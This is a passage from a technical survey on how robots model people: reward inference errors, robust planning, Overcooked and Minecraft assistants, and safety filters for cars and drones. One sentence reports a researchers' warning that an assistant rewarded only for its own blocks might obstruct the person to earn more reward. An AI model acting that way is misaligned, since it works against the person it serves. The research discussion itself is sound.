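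They also prove that small differences in behaviour can correspond to large differences in reward, for every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with preferences. Suppose someone prefers the right-hand route by 0.01 points and β = 1. The model predicts that they go right on 50.25% of trips. If they actually go right on 49.75%, the robot infers that they prefer left by 0.01 points, and the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1.

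The robot's choice has the greatest possible regret as a share of what was at stake, but the mistake is small because only a hundredth of a point was at stake. The bound from the Lunar Lander study, which limits the plain error in θ, would correctly count it as small. STARC ignores scale by design, so it scores a reversed weak preference the same as a reversed strong one.

Errors about discounting are more serious, because potential shaping lets even the slightest one ruin the learned reward. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the person's is 0.89. Under the robot's assumption, a reward of 900 points for entering the kitchen and −1,000 for leaving it explains the person's walks exactly as well as no reward for either. At a discount factor of 0.89, that same reward makes a detour through the kitchen worth 900 − 890 = 10 points, which could outweigh everything the person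 cares about. A smaller mismatch can do as much damage if the shaping rewards are larger. Skalse and Abate proved that, in the worst case, such errors lead to a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more, where 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. Errors about what the person's actions lead to cause the same problem through redistribution instead of shaping.

Some error of this kind is hard to avoid. Published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, and Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research in which people don't discount by a constant factor. Ruling out some rewards in advance can help a lot. In the kitchen example, if the designer is sure that nothing in the house is worth more than 10 points, the largest possible distortion from the kitchen falls to 0.1 points. This works as long as the limit doesn't exclude the true reward.

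### Planning for the worst compatible reward

A robot that can't tell which candidate reward is right can still choose a policy that does tolerably under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most learning methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and optimise it as if it were the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. For example, the statement that a person prefers one path to another rules out every reward that scores the second path higher. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the *feasible set*. The robot then chooses the policy whose largest regret over this set is smallest:

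$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big[J^*(r)-J^\pi(r)\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the feasible set, J^π(r) is the policy's expected reward under r, and J*(r) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve under r. As long as the true reward is in the feasible set, the robot's regret can't be higher than the resulting number.

With the two rewards from the wet floor, a robot on the dry floor that always crosses risks a regret of 1.4, and one that always stays put risks 3.4. Crossing at random 71% of the time limits the expected regret to 0.99 under either reward, which is the best available guarantee but still not very good. Lazzati and Metelli use this number to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If it is too high, the robot needs more feedback before it acts.

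A robot could also guard against the worst case by maximising its lowest possible reward instead of minimising its highest possible regret. It would then never cross, because staying put is worth 0 under both rewards. This is more cautious, but such a robot will often do nothing.

Lazzati and Metelli say that the task and the feedback determine whether a computer can solve the general problem efficiently. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower problem of how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another. The guarantee also depends on the human model, because a wrong model can exclude the true reward. If a designer treated the trips of the person with the habit as near-optimal, only rewards that favour the left route would remain, and a robot planning for the worst of those would still go left.

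### Watching people in several environments

Getting better evidence is often easier than planning around bad evidence. Both people cross the wet floor 73% of the time, but one crosses the dry floor 97% of the time and the other 20%, so observing a few trips when the floor is dry would be enough to tell them apart.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) turns this into a method. In each round, the robot picks one environment from a fixed set, such as different arrangements of walls, and watches an expert perform the task there. It first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where it would learn most from the expert about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of.

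The paper proves that the largest regret over all the environments in the set then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments doesn't affect this rate, although the first phase takes longer when there are more. In an environment outside the set, an extra error can remain from aspects of the reward that matter there but that no environment in the set reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this error, so the designer has to start with a varied set.

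In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a simulated expert walked towards three goals of different value. A robot that chose the mazes by this rule from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as a robot that went through them in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When walls block every goal but leave open space, a noisily rational expert wanders at random, which shows that the remaining squares are all equally good.

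The researchers also trained robots on ten irregularly varied environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the largest loss was 0.126 for the robot that chose its environments from the start, 0.196 for the one that took turns and 0.244 for one that had seen only a single environment. Copying the expert from a single environment, without inferring any reward, gave 0.200, so a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than imitation did. The robot with the lowest loss had skipped the first phase, which the proof requires, and including that phase raised the loss to 0.136.

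All these experts behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. The paper proves that when experts make mistakes, the robot's regret has an additional term proportional to the regret of the expert's own behaviour. A person who performs the task slightly badly therefore teaches the robot to do so too, and more demonstrations don't correct this. This penalty is mild compared with what a small mismatch can do in Skalse and Abate's worst cases.

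However, this result holds only if a single reward very close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. With the experiments' settings, the two rewards' lists of weights can differ by at most about 0.000005, while each list can have a length of up to 1. An expert whose β is 10% off would usually fall outside this limit.

Real people may also be least predictable in the environments that the method rates as most informative. In a maze with no path to the goal, the simulated expert wanders at random for 100 steps. A person would probably look for a way through the walls, then stop and ask what was going on. A robot that expected random wandering could conclude that the person liked the spot where they stopped.

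## A kitchen partner with the right reward and the wrong model of people

A person and a robot each pick one of two doors without seeing the other's choice. If both pick door A, they score 10 points. If both pick door B, they score 8, and otherwise they score nothing. The robot knows these rewards exactly, so it has nothing to learn about what the person wants. It expects the person to choose optimally and pick A, so it picks A too, expecting 10 points.

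The real person takes B 70% of the time, out of habit. The robot earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average by choosing A, but could have earned 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by choosing B. Its regret is 2.6 points per round, even though its reward function is correct.

Modelling the partner as noisily rational doesn't help. A modelled person who values door A at 10 and door B at 8 takes A more often than B at every positive β, and A is the robot's better choice whenever the person takes it in more than 44% of rounds. The robot lacks a fact about this person's habits, which the reward function doesn't contain. The theorem about the supervision game holds without such facts because the person's next move doesn't affect the score in that game.

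### Cooks trained with copies of themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, looked for this failure in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The agents learned from this shared reward. The researchers also gave them extra points for intermediate steps, but phased those points out during training.

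One agent learned by *self-play*, or playing with a copy of itself. Agents trained this way had already done very well against human experts at Go and StarCraft, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the method's weakness doesn't show in competitive games. If an agent prepares for a perfect opponent, the real opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and it hurts more if the agent was counting on a perfect move.

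A second agent learned by playing within a population of three. A third learned by playing with an imitation model, a neural network trained to copy what people do. The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people in each of five kitchens. They trained this partner on half of the recordings and used the other half to train a separate imitation model, the proxy, which stood in for a person in the tests.

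The agents trained with themselves scored very well with each other but drastically worse with the proxy. They struggled to match an imitation model paired with the proxy. The agent trained with the imitation model did much better. The researchers also trained an agent with the proxy itself, to show how much a team could score with this partner if the agent's model of it were exactly right. That team scored less than two self-play agents together, because the proxy plays imperfectly. A better human model could recover only the difference between that team's score and the lower scores the other agents got with the proxy.

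In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tested agents that planned their moves by search. A planner that assumed an optimal partner did badly, largely because it planned for a partner that moved much faster than people do. A planner with the exact model of the proxy did well. But a planner that used the other imitation model often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game, because neither made a random move that would have broken the loop.

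Each of 60 people then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was significant over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). These results leave out 41 games, including those of people who mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The excluded games matter because a household robot will have to deal with people who get in its way.

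The table shows what the kitchens required and how agents trained with copies of themselves failed with people. The last two observations come from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), which compared the same types of agent with a newer one.

| Kitchen | What it demands | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding each other in a small space | The agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when a person was standing in it |
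| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work by who is closer to what | The agent used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a ring without blocking each other | The agent expected one direction of travel and kept colliding with the person until they gave way |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items, since neither cook can deliver soup alone | The agent got stuck more often than the newer one |
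| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it | The agent only passed onions and never delivered the soup |

The differences between agents were smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, for example by staying out of a corner that the agent kept using. If so, the team's score partly reflects how well the person adapts to the robot. The agent trained with the imitation model couldn't learn to rely on people adapting, because its training partner never adapted. It often followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but it kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the pot, even with a person in the way.

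### Partners for unfamiliar people

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it might help by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the model resembles people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on many kitchens to test whether variety could make up for the lack of human data. Much of the later work has pursued variety, with considerable success.

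One common method is *fictitious co-play*. As *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes it, the designer trains eight self-play agents, saves each at three stages of training, and then trains a new agent to play with all 24 saved versions. The new agent therefore plays with beginners as well as experts, and with partners that have different habits.

The doors show how training with varied partners can help a robot learn a new person's habit during play. Suppose half of the training partners take A on 70% of rounds and the other half take B on 70%. With a new partner, the robot expects each door half the time, so it takes A, which is worth 5 points on average against 4 for B. If the partner takes B, the chance that they are the kind who usually takes B rises to 70%. The robot now expects B in 58% of rounds, which makes B worth 4.6 points and A worth 4.2, so it switches to B.

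The 2021 paper rewarded the training partners for behaving differently from one another, and made the agent practise more with those it found hardest to work with. This agent and a person scored about as much as two people together, averaged over the five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the agent delivered soup in either direction depending on where the person stood. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents in the same kitchen with 25 people. Only the agent trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions scored higher than the average for people playing with an expert human.

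Training with varied partners helps only if they include the kind of person the robot will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and an agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The agent's training partners differed in skill and routine, but they had all learned to maximise the game's score, so none avoided onions out of dislike. The paper's remedy is to add training partners with such preferences, even when those preferences lower the score.

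In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried something close to what Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained agents with a single partner across many computer-generated environments and found that the agents learned general cooperative skills that carried over to new partners and new problems.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied partners and environments together. One of their tasks resembles the doors: two players score only if they reach the same one of two goals and stay there. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, an agent trained in many environments, but only with a copy of itself, scored about half as much as their agent. So even an agent that has seen many environments can develop habits that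 only a copy of itself can follow.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play in two of the original Overcooked kitchens with six types of agent, including their own. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, or on recordings of people, yet it scored significantly higher than the other five. The players also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

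The agent was trained partly to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored higher. A robot with this pattern of errors would be worst at predicting the least skilled people. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent's internal representation captures a partner's general skill more than what the partner is about to do.

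In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the players' strategies as computer programs. Each model had up to two hours to write and revise a program, and could test it only by pairing it with copies of itself. In one kitchen from a harder version of Overcooked, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their own copies but 36 with agents from separate training runs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 and 191 respectively.

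More capable models didn't automatically write cooperative programs. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score highest with a copy of themselves, rather than with an unfamiliar partner, the stronger models' programs scored higher with their copies, but their scores fell more when they were paired with other programs. Programs written by similar models may also work well together because the models learned similar things in training. The study included bots that imitate human players of the card game Hanabi or follow their conventions, but no live human partners. Chirra and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

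### When the robot must infer the goal as well

The cook who dislikes onions wants something the agent doesn't know about. To help such a person, a robot needs a human model twice. Write h for everything that has happened so far, a_R for the robot's action and a_H for the person's. For a single round, the robot should choose the a_R that maximises

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h) \sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid h, \theta)\, R_\theta(a_R, a_H)$$

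The first probability comes from reward inference, in which the robot uses a human model to work out what the person wants from what they do. The second is a prediction of what the person will do next given what they want, which also requires a human model. If inference succeeds completely, the first probability becomes 1 for θ* and 0 for everything else, but the second doesn't change. In the door game, the robot still has to compare 10 × P(A) with 8 × P(B), and it still chooses wrongly if it expects the person to take A.

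A model can be good for one of these uses and bad for the other. An imitation model that predicts "B, 70% of the time" is all the robot needs at the doors, although it doesn't show why the person goes there. The neural network that predicted people's moves in mazes well but inferred a worthless reward had the same limitation. Prediction is easier to check because the robot soon sees whether the person took A, whereas it never observes θ*.

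In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for an *assistance game*, another name for CIRL, in which only the person knows the shared reward at the start. The person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point if it takes it further away.

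A standard reinforcement learning method trained directly on the score learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points. Even after extensive tuning, it contributed only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. Before it moves, the assistant simulates many continuations. In each one, it picks an action for itself, draws a likely action for the person, revises its estimate of the plan based on that action, and adds up the points it expects. It then favours the actions its search explored most, which tend to have the best results. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

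The simulated person in these games is a human model, and the assistant learns to make both of its predictions from that model. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight such models. Two had learned to build houses for maximum reward, and one of them acted randomly enough to approximate noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of 18 games in which five people built houses, alone in half of them and with a human assistant in the rest. The last three combined imitation with planning to pursue the goal in a humanlike way. The table shows results for both reward-based models and the best model of each of the other two kinds. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicted what people did when building alone.

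| Human model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the person's real action a probability of about 14%, while 12.23 means about five in a million. So the most common assumption in reward inference predicted people's actions worst. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built far too slowly.

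The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with imitation plus planning did best. Each assistant learned from the same model both to guess the person's plan and to predict their next action, so this comparison can't show which kind of error caused the poor results. The agents in the Overcooked experiments already knew the reward, so those experiments isolate the effect of prediction.

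Laidlaw and colleagues tested an AssistanceZero assistant, trained with the combined model, with 16 people. Each person built the same house alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human, in varying order. People needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant removed others like them. But nobody in the study worked with an assistant trained on one of the bad human models, so the evidence that the choice of model matters here comes only from simulated people.

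### Where a collision costs only time

Points in these games are the true reward, so scores help show whether a robot has low regret. A low score doesn't by itself mean high regret, because the partner limits what even the best possible policy can earn. In the doors example, a robot that earns 5.6 points has no regret because no policy could earn more with that partner, even though a perfect pair would earn 10.

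The scores don't measure whether an agent avoids severe harm. When two cooks collide in Overcooked, they lose a little time, and an agent can make up for it by delivering soup faster. In the Minecraft game, a misplaced block lowers the score by one point, and either player can remove it. Neither game contains anything like hot coffee, so a high score can't show that a robot would handle it safely near people.

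These scores also don't test whether a person can stop the robot. The cooks in Coordination Ring had no way to tell the agent to stop, and ended the collisions by giving way themselves. The Minecraft assistant responds when someone breaks a block, but it treats this as evidence about the plan, and no plan includes an instruction to stop. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding some assistants only for their own blocks, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building.

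Some researchers now measure more than points. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games of Overcooked, and the researchers counted collisions per soup delivered. An agent trained with varied, imperfect partners collided with people significantly less often than the comparison agents did. Every collision counted the same, which is reasonable in a game where nobody can get hurt.

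## A robot moving near a person it mispredicts

A wrong guess about what a person will do can make two cooks collide and lose a moment in Overcooked, but on a motorway it can kill. Autonomous cars had usually predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way, which made the cars defensive. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that relies on predicting how drivers will react to the car. The car merges in front of someone to make them slow down, blocks two lanes to get them to move to a third, or backs up slightly at a junction so that they go first.

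### A car that counts on others to brake

For each manoeuvre u_R it could make, the car works out which response u_H would be best for the other driver. It then picks the manoeuvre that scores highest once the driver has responded:

$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

The car plans using its own reward function, R_R, and the other driver's, R_H, which the researchers inferred beforehand from demonstrations. Dragan explains in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) that the model assumes the driver already knows what the car is about to do. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward by planning with this model than by treating people as moving obstacles.

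Suppose merging in front of a driver scores 5 points more than merging behind, and a crash scores −1,000 (these numbers are invented). The car predicts that the driver will brake, so it merges in front. If one driver in a hundred is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, merging in front scores 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5 points on average, so the car should have merged behind. Merging in front is better only if fewer than about one driver in 200 fails to brake. The car's and the driver's reward functions are both correct here, since both penalize a crash, and the car's only error is its prediction of what the driver will do.

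*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) assumes noisy rationality, but this doesn't solve the problem. In that model, a mistake becomes exponentially less likely the more points it loses, whereas a driver looking at a phone fails to brake however bad the result would be. If a crash also loses the driver 1,000 points, the rationality parameter β has to be as low as 0.0046 before the model gives a 1% chance of not braking. A driver with that β would choose almost at random between options 5 points apart.

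In the 2018 paper, the car can also test the other driver by edging towards their lane, because attentive drivers will brake and distracted ones will carry on. It chooses such moves using a bonus for how much the reaction is likely to reveal about the driver. This worked significantly better than only watching, but a driver who brakes during the test can still look down a moment later.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a copy of the 2016 driver model against real traffic. They tried to learn a separate reward function from each of 5,581 lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways, and failed for 41% of them. For the other 3,279, they put a simulated driver with the learned reward into the same situation and gave it perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move.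 The simulated driver changed lanes, as the real driver had, in only 40.2% of cases. It crashed in 26.7%, left the road in 15.0%, and otherwise stayed behind the car in front.

Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a car, so they couldn't measure how dangerous these errors would be. The most common error was predicting a crash that never happened, which would make a car brake or swerve for no reason. None of the real drivers in the sample crashed, so the test provides little evidence about the rare driver who fails to react.

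### Lowering confidence when the forecast fails

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) accept that forecasts will sometimes be wrong and try to make the robot detect when they are. Their robot is a small drone that crosses a room where a person is walking. It predicts the person's path with the noisily rational model, in which a step has a higher value if it makes the total walk to the goal shorter. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the drone's confidence in its own model instead of as a fact about the person. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm similarly used β to discount pushes that didn't fit its model.

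After each step, the drone updates the probability of every candidate β by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta)=\frac{P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta)\,b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta')\,b_t(\beta')}$$

Here x_t is where the person is, u_t is the step they take, and b_t(β) is the current probability of β. About ten candidate values of β are enough, so the drone can do this in real time.

In a simplified example, a woman walks towards a distant door in steps of 1 metre and can go forward, left, right or back. A step to the side makes her walk about 1 metre longer, and a step back makes it 2 metres longer. The drone considers two values of β. With β = 10, it gives a forward step a probability of 99.99% and a step to the left 0.005%. With β = 0.05, it gives each of the four directions a probability between 24% and 26%. Three steps ahead, the forecast with β = 10 puts nearly all its probability on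 one spot, while the forecast with β = 0.05 spreads it over 16.

The odds on β = 10 start even and multiply by 3.8 with each forward step, reaching about 640,000 to 1 after ten steps. Then she steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model. One sideways step divides the odds by about 5,500, which still leaves them at 116 to 1 for β = 10, the confident forecast. It takes a second sideways step to turn the odds in favour of β = 0.05, at 47 to 1.

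A long run of good forecasts can therefore delay the drone's reaction to a bad one. Fisac and colleagues give older observations less weight by moving the probabilities back towards even between steps. If a tenth of the probability returns to an even split each time, the drone never starts a step with odds above 19 to 1 in favour of the confident forecast. A single sideways step by the person then makes the odds 290 to 1 against it.

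The drone uses the resulting forecast to reject any point on its path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. A collision means entering a 30-centimetre square around the person, which the drone enlarges by the farthest it could stray from its planned path. It judges each path by its riskiest moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, since three moments with a risk of 1% each could add up to nearly 3%, and they rely on constant replanning to correct it.

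They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then simulated the drone flying through the room while the recordings played. They compared the adaptive drone with one that kept β at 10 and one that kept it at 0.05.

| What the person did | Distance the adaptive drone kept | Time the adaptive drone took |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a goal the drone knew | About the same as the others | About the same as the others |
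| Avoided a spill the drone didn't know about | Larger than both others | Shorter than both others |
| Walked to two known goals, then an unknown one | About the same as the others | Several seconds shorter than both others |

The drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive drone did, probably because a low β describes someone wandering at random, not someone walking steadily to an unexpected place. In the example above, four steps to the left in a row have a probability of only 0.4%. A drone with a 1% limit would therefore treat the spot four metres to her left as free, even if she were walking straight to it.

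The people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, which fit the method's assumption that people won't react. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

### How quickly confidence has to fall

At a normal walking speed of 1.42 metres per second, the second sideways step takes about 0.7 seconds. If the woman is heading for a robot that is approaching her at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 1.7 metres in that time. The robot has to lower its confidence in its predictions while it still has room to stop.

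The time needed to compute a forecast adds to this. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that at these speeds the gap shrinks by 0.24 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds, a large part of the width of a human body. Their method simulates 8,192 possible walks at once on a graphics processor. It took 0.008 seconds to forecast ten steps for one person, during which the gap would shrink by 2 centimetres. An ordinary program on a standard processor took 2.5 seconds, during which the gap would shrink by 6 metres.

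Lu and colleagues then had a real robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room among people walking to random places. With five people, it updated its forecasts 11 times a second. With two people and a different planner, it updated them 45 times a second and drove at up to 1.1 metres per second. There were still near misses, which the researchers attribute to errors in tracking people and to people moving in ways the model didn't predict, neither of which faster computation fixes.

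At first, the forecasts of where several people might go covered most of the room, so the robot was too cautious to be useful. The researchers therefore had it assume that people who are standing still won't suddenly move off fast, which is much the same assumption the robot with the hot coffee made about its owner's daughter.

### What a safety filter does

A safety filter can protect people without predicting where they want to go. The designer defines a *forbidden set* of states that must never occur, such as a moving robot touching a person. A computer then uses a method, typically *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, to find the states from which the robot can still avoid the forbidden set whatever the person does. While the robot runs, the planner controls it inside this safe region, and the filter takes over at the edge.

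A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs half a second to stop, and travels 0.25 metres in that time. A person walking towards it at up to 2 metres per second can cover another metre. The filter therefore has to start braking when they are 1.25 metres apart. At 1.2 metres they have not collided, but braking is no longer guaranteed to stop the robot in time.

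The general calculation is

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}V\big(f(x,u_R,u_H)\big)\Big\}$$

where g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative inside the forbidden set, and f gives the next state. The "max" and "min" mean that the robot does its best while the person does the worst thing possible. V(x) is then the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee from now on, and a state is safe if V(x) isn't negative. The computer can solve the equation on a grid of states, but this becomes impractical beyond about seven dimensions, as Hu notes in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026). For larger problems, engineers approximate V with neural networks and lose the guarantee.

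Such a filter can help even a robot that knows θ*, because when the robot mispredicts the person, braking can be better by the person's own standards than the action the planner chose.

The filter needs no information about preferences, but it depends on three other things. First, its limit on how people move must be correct. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres while the robot stops, so a gap of 1.25 metres is too small. Second, its sensing must be correct, because it can't brake for a child hidden behind a chair. Third, its forbidden set must include every harm that matters. If the set includes only collisions, the filter may brake so hard that the coffee spills on the girl.

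### Assuming less than the worst

In one second, a person who can move at 2 metres per second could reach any point in a disc with a radius of 2 metres. A robot that keeps out of the whole disc gives up 12.6 square metres. For five people, the discs have a total area of 63 square metres, which is more than the 52 square metres of the room in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Planning two seconds ahead makes each disc four times as large. A robot that uses reachability blocks off less space, because it allows for its own ability to brake or turn away as the person moves, but it still treats everyone as if they were trying to cause a crash.

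*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends Fisac and colleagues' idea to drivers who react to each other. The robot car infers whether the other driver is yielding or expects the car to yield, and uses β to measure how well either role explains the driver's behaviour. It discards every future path with a probability of 0.001 or less, then computes the safe region using the driver's remaining range of acceleration and steering. When a driver fits neither role, β falls, far more paths become plausible, and the safety filter again guards against the worst case.

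The table shows the share of time steps in which the filter took over from the planner at a simulated roundabout. Each figure is an average over 20 encounters.

| Simulated driver | Filter that assumes the worst | Tian and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model predicts | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| Behaves roughly as the model predicts | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| Is distracted and doesn't react | 42.1% | 41.7% |

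Neither filter allowed a collision, but 20 encounters without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level. When the researchers kept the driver model but removed the confidence estimate, the car crashed in 25% of its encounters with the distracted driver. When they kept the confidence estimate but assumed that drivers don't react to the car, cooperative drivers looked irrational, and the filter intervened about as often as a worst-case filter. The filter therefore needs both the confidence estimate and a model of how drivers react to the car.

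Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. Their filter flagged fewer of these than the worst-case filter did, but it still flagged some of the drivers' manoeuvres.

A filter that restricts a robot less when it is confident about a person's behaviour is vulnerable to people who mislead it. Hu examined this with a simulated car and a person crossing the road, who might be on foot or riding a Segway at up to 8 metres per second. The filter stops guarding against either possibility once the probability of that possibility falls below 20%. The simulated person was trained to cause accidents and learned to move in ways that kept the filter's estimate uncertain.

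In 1,000 trials, the car avoided both collisions and leaving the road 94.3% of the time with the filter that used inference, and 77.7% of the time with the one that didn't. It reached its goal in 99.8% of trials with the first filter and 37.6% with the second. Both filters were neural approximations, so even the one that assumed the worst didn't guarantee safety.

Hu then ran 20,000 trials with a slightly stricter filter. In 475 of them, the person did something outside the range the car had inferred, and 338 of these (71%) ended in failure. When the inference held, only about 0.5% of trials failed. Hu's remedy is a classifier that predicts from the starting situation whether the inference will hold. If it probably won't, the car hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter. The classifier rejected about 5% of situations. In 20,000 trials that started from situations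 it accepted, failures fell from 438 to 107, and 101 of the 107 still involved a wrong inference.

From these trials, Hu calculates with 99.999% confidence that at most 0.79% of further encounters will fail. This bound applies to encounters with the same simulated opponent, sampled the same way. It also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how encounters typically unfold, which is doubtful when people react to the car. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a related statistical method to make a filter more cautious when human behaviour is more uncertain.

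### Gentler corrections and harder harms

A filter that waits until the edge of the safe region and then takes over completely can startle the person at the controls. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for racing drivers that changes their steering and braking as little as possible. It builds on a rule called a *control barrier function*:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{driver}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{\text{next}})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

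Here h is the safety margin and α is the largest share of it that the car may use up in one time step. With α = 0.2, a margin of 1 can shrink to 0.8, then to 0.64, and so on, but never to zero. A driver who brakes late for a corner gets some extra braking on the way in, instead of losing control of the car at the last moment, while a driver who brakes early notices nothing.

Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. It improved safety and satisfaction over unaided driving without making people feel less in control. People also felt more in control and more comfortable with it than with a filter that steps in at the last moment, and it was at least as robust. The filter doesn't need a model of what the driver intends, but its protection depends on the accuracy of a safety margin it learned by trial and error in the simulator. This kind of rule also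 intervenes more smoothly than a last-moment override but generally protects a smaller region.

Spilling is harder to define than leaving the track. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks up the bottom of the bag, it reaches a point where nothing has fallen out yet but no movement can prevent the spill. To find such points, the researchers trained a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change with the robot's actions. A second network learned from labelled images which states count as failures. The researchers then ran the reachability calculation inside the world model.

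When a person steered the arm remotely, the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill, and it still worked with bags of a different colour. Adding a filter of this kind to a controller trained by imitation reduced safety failures by 63.6%.

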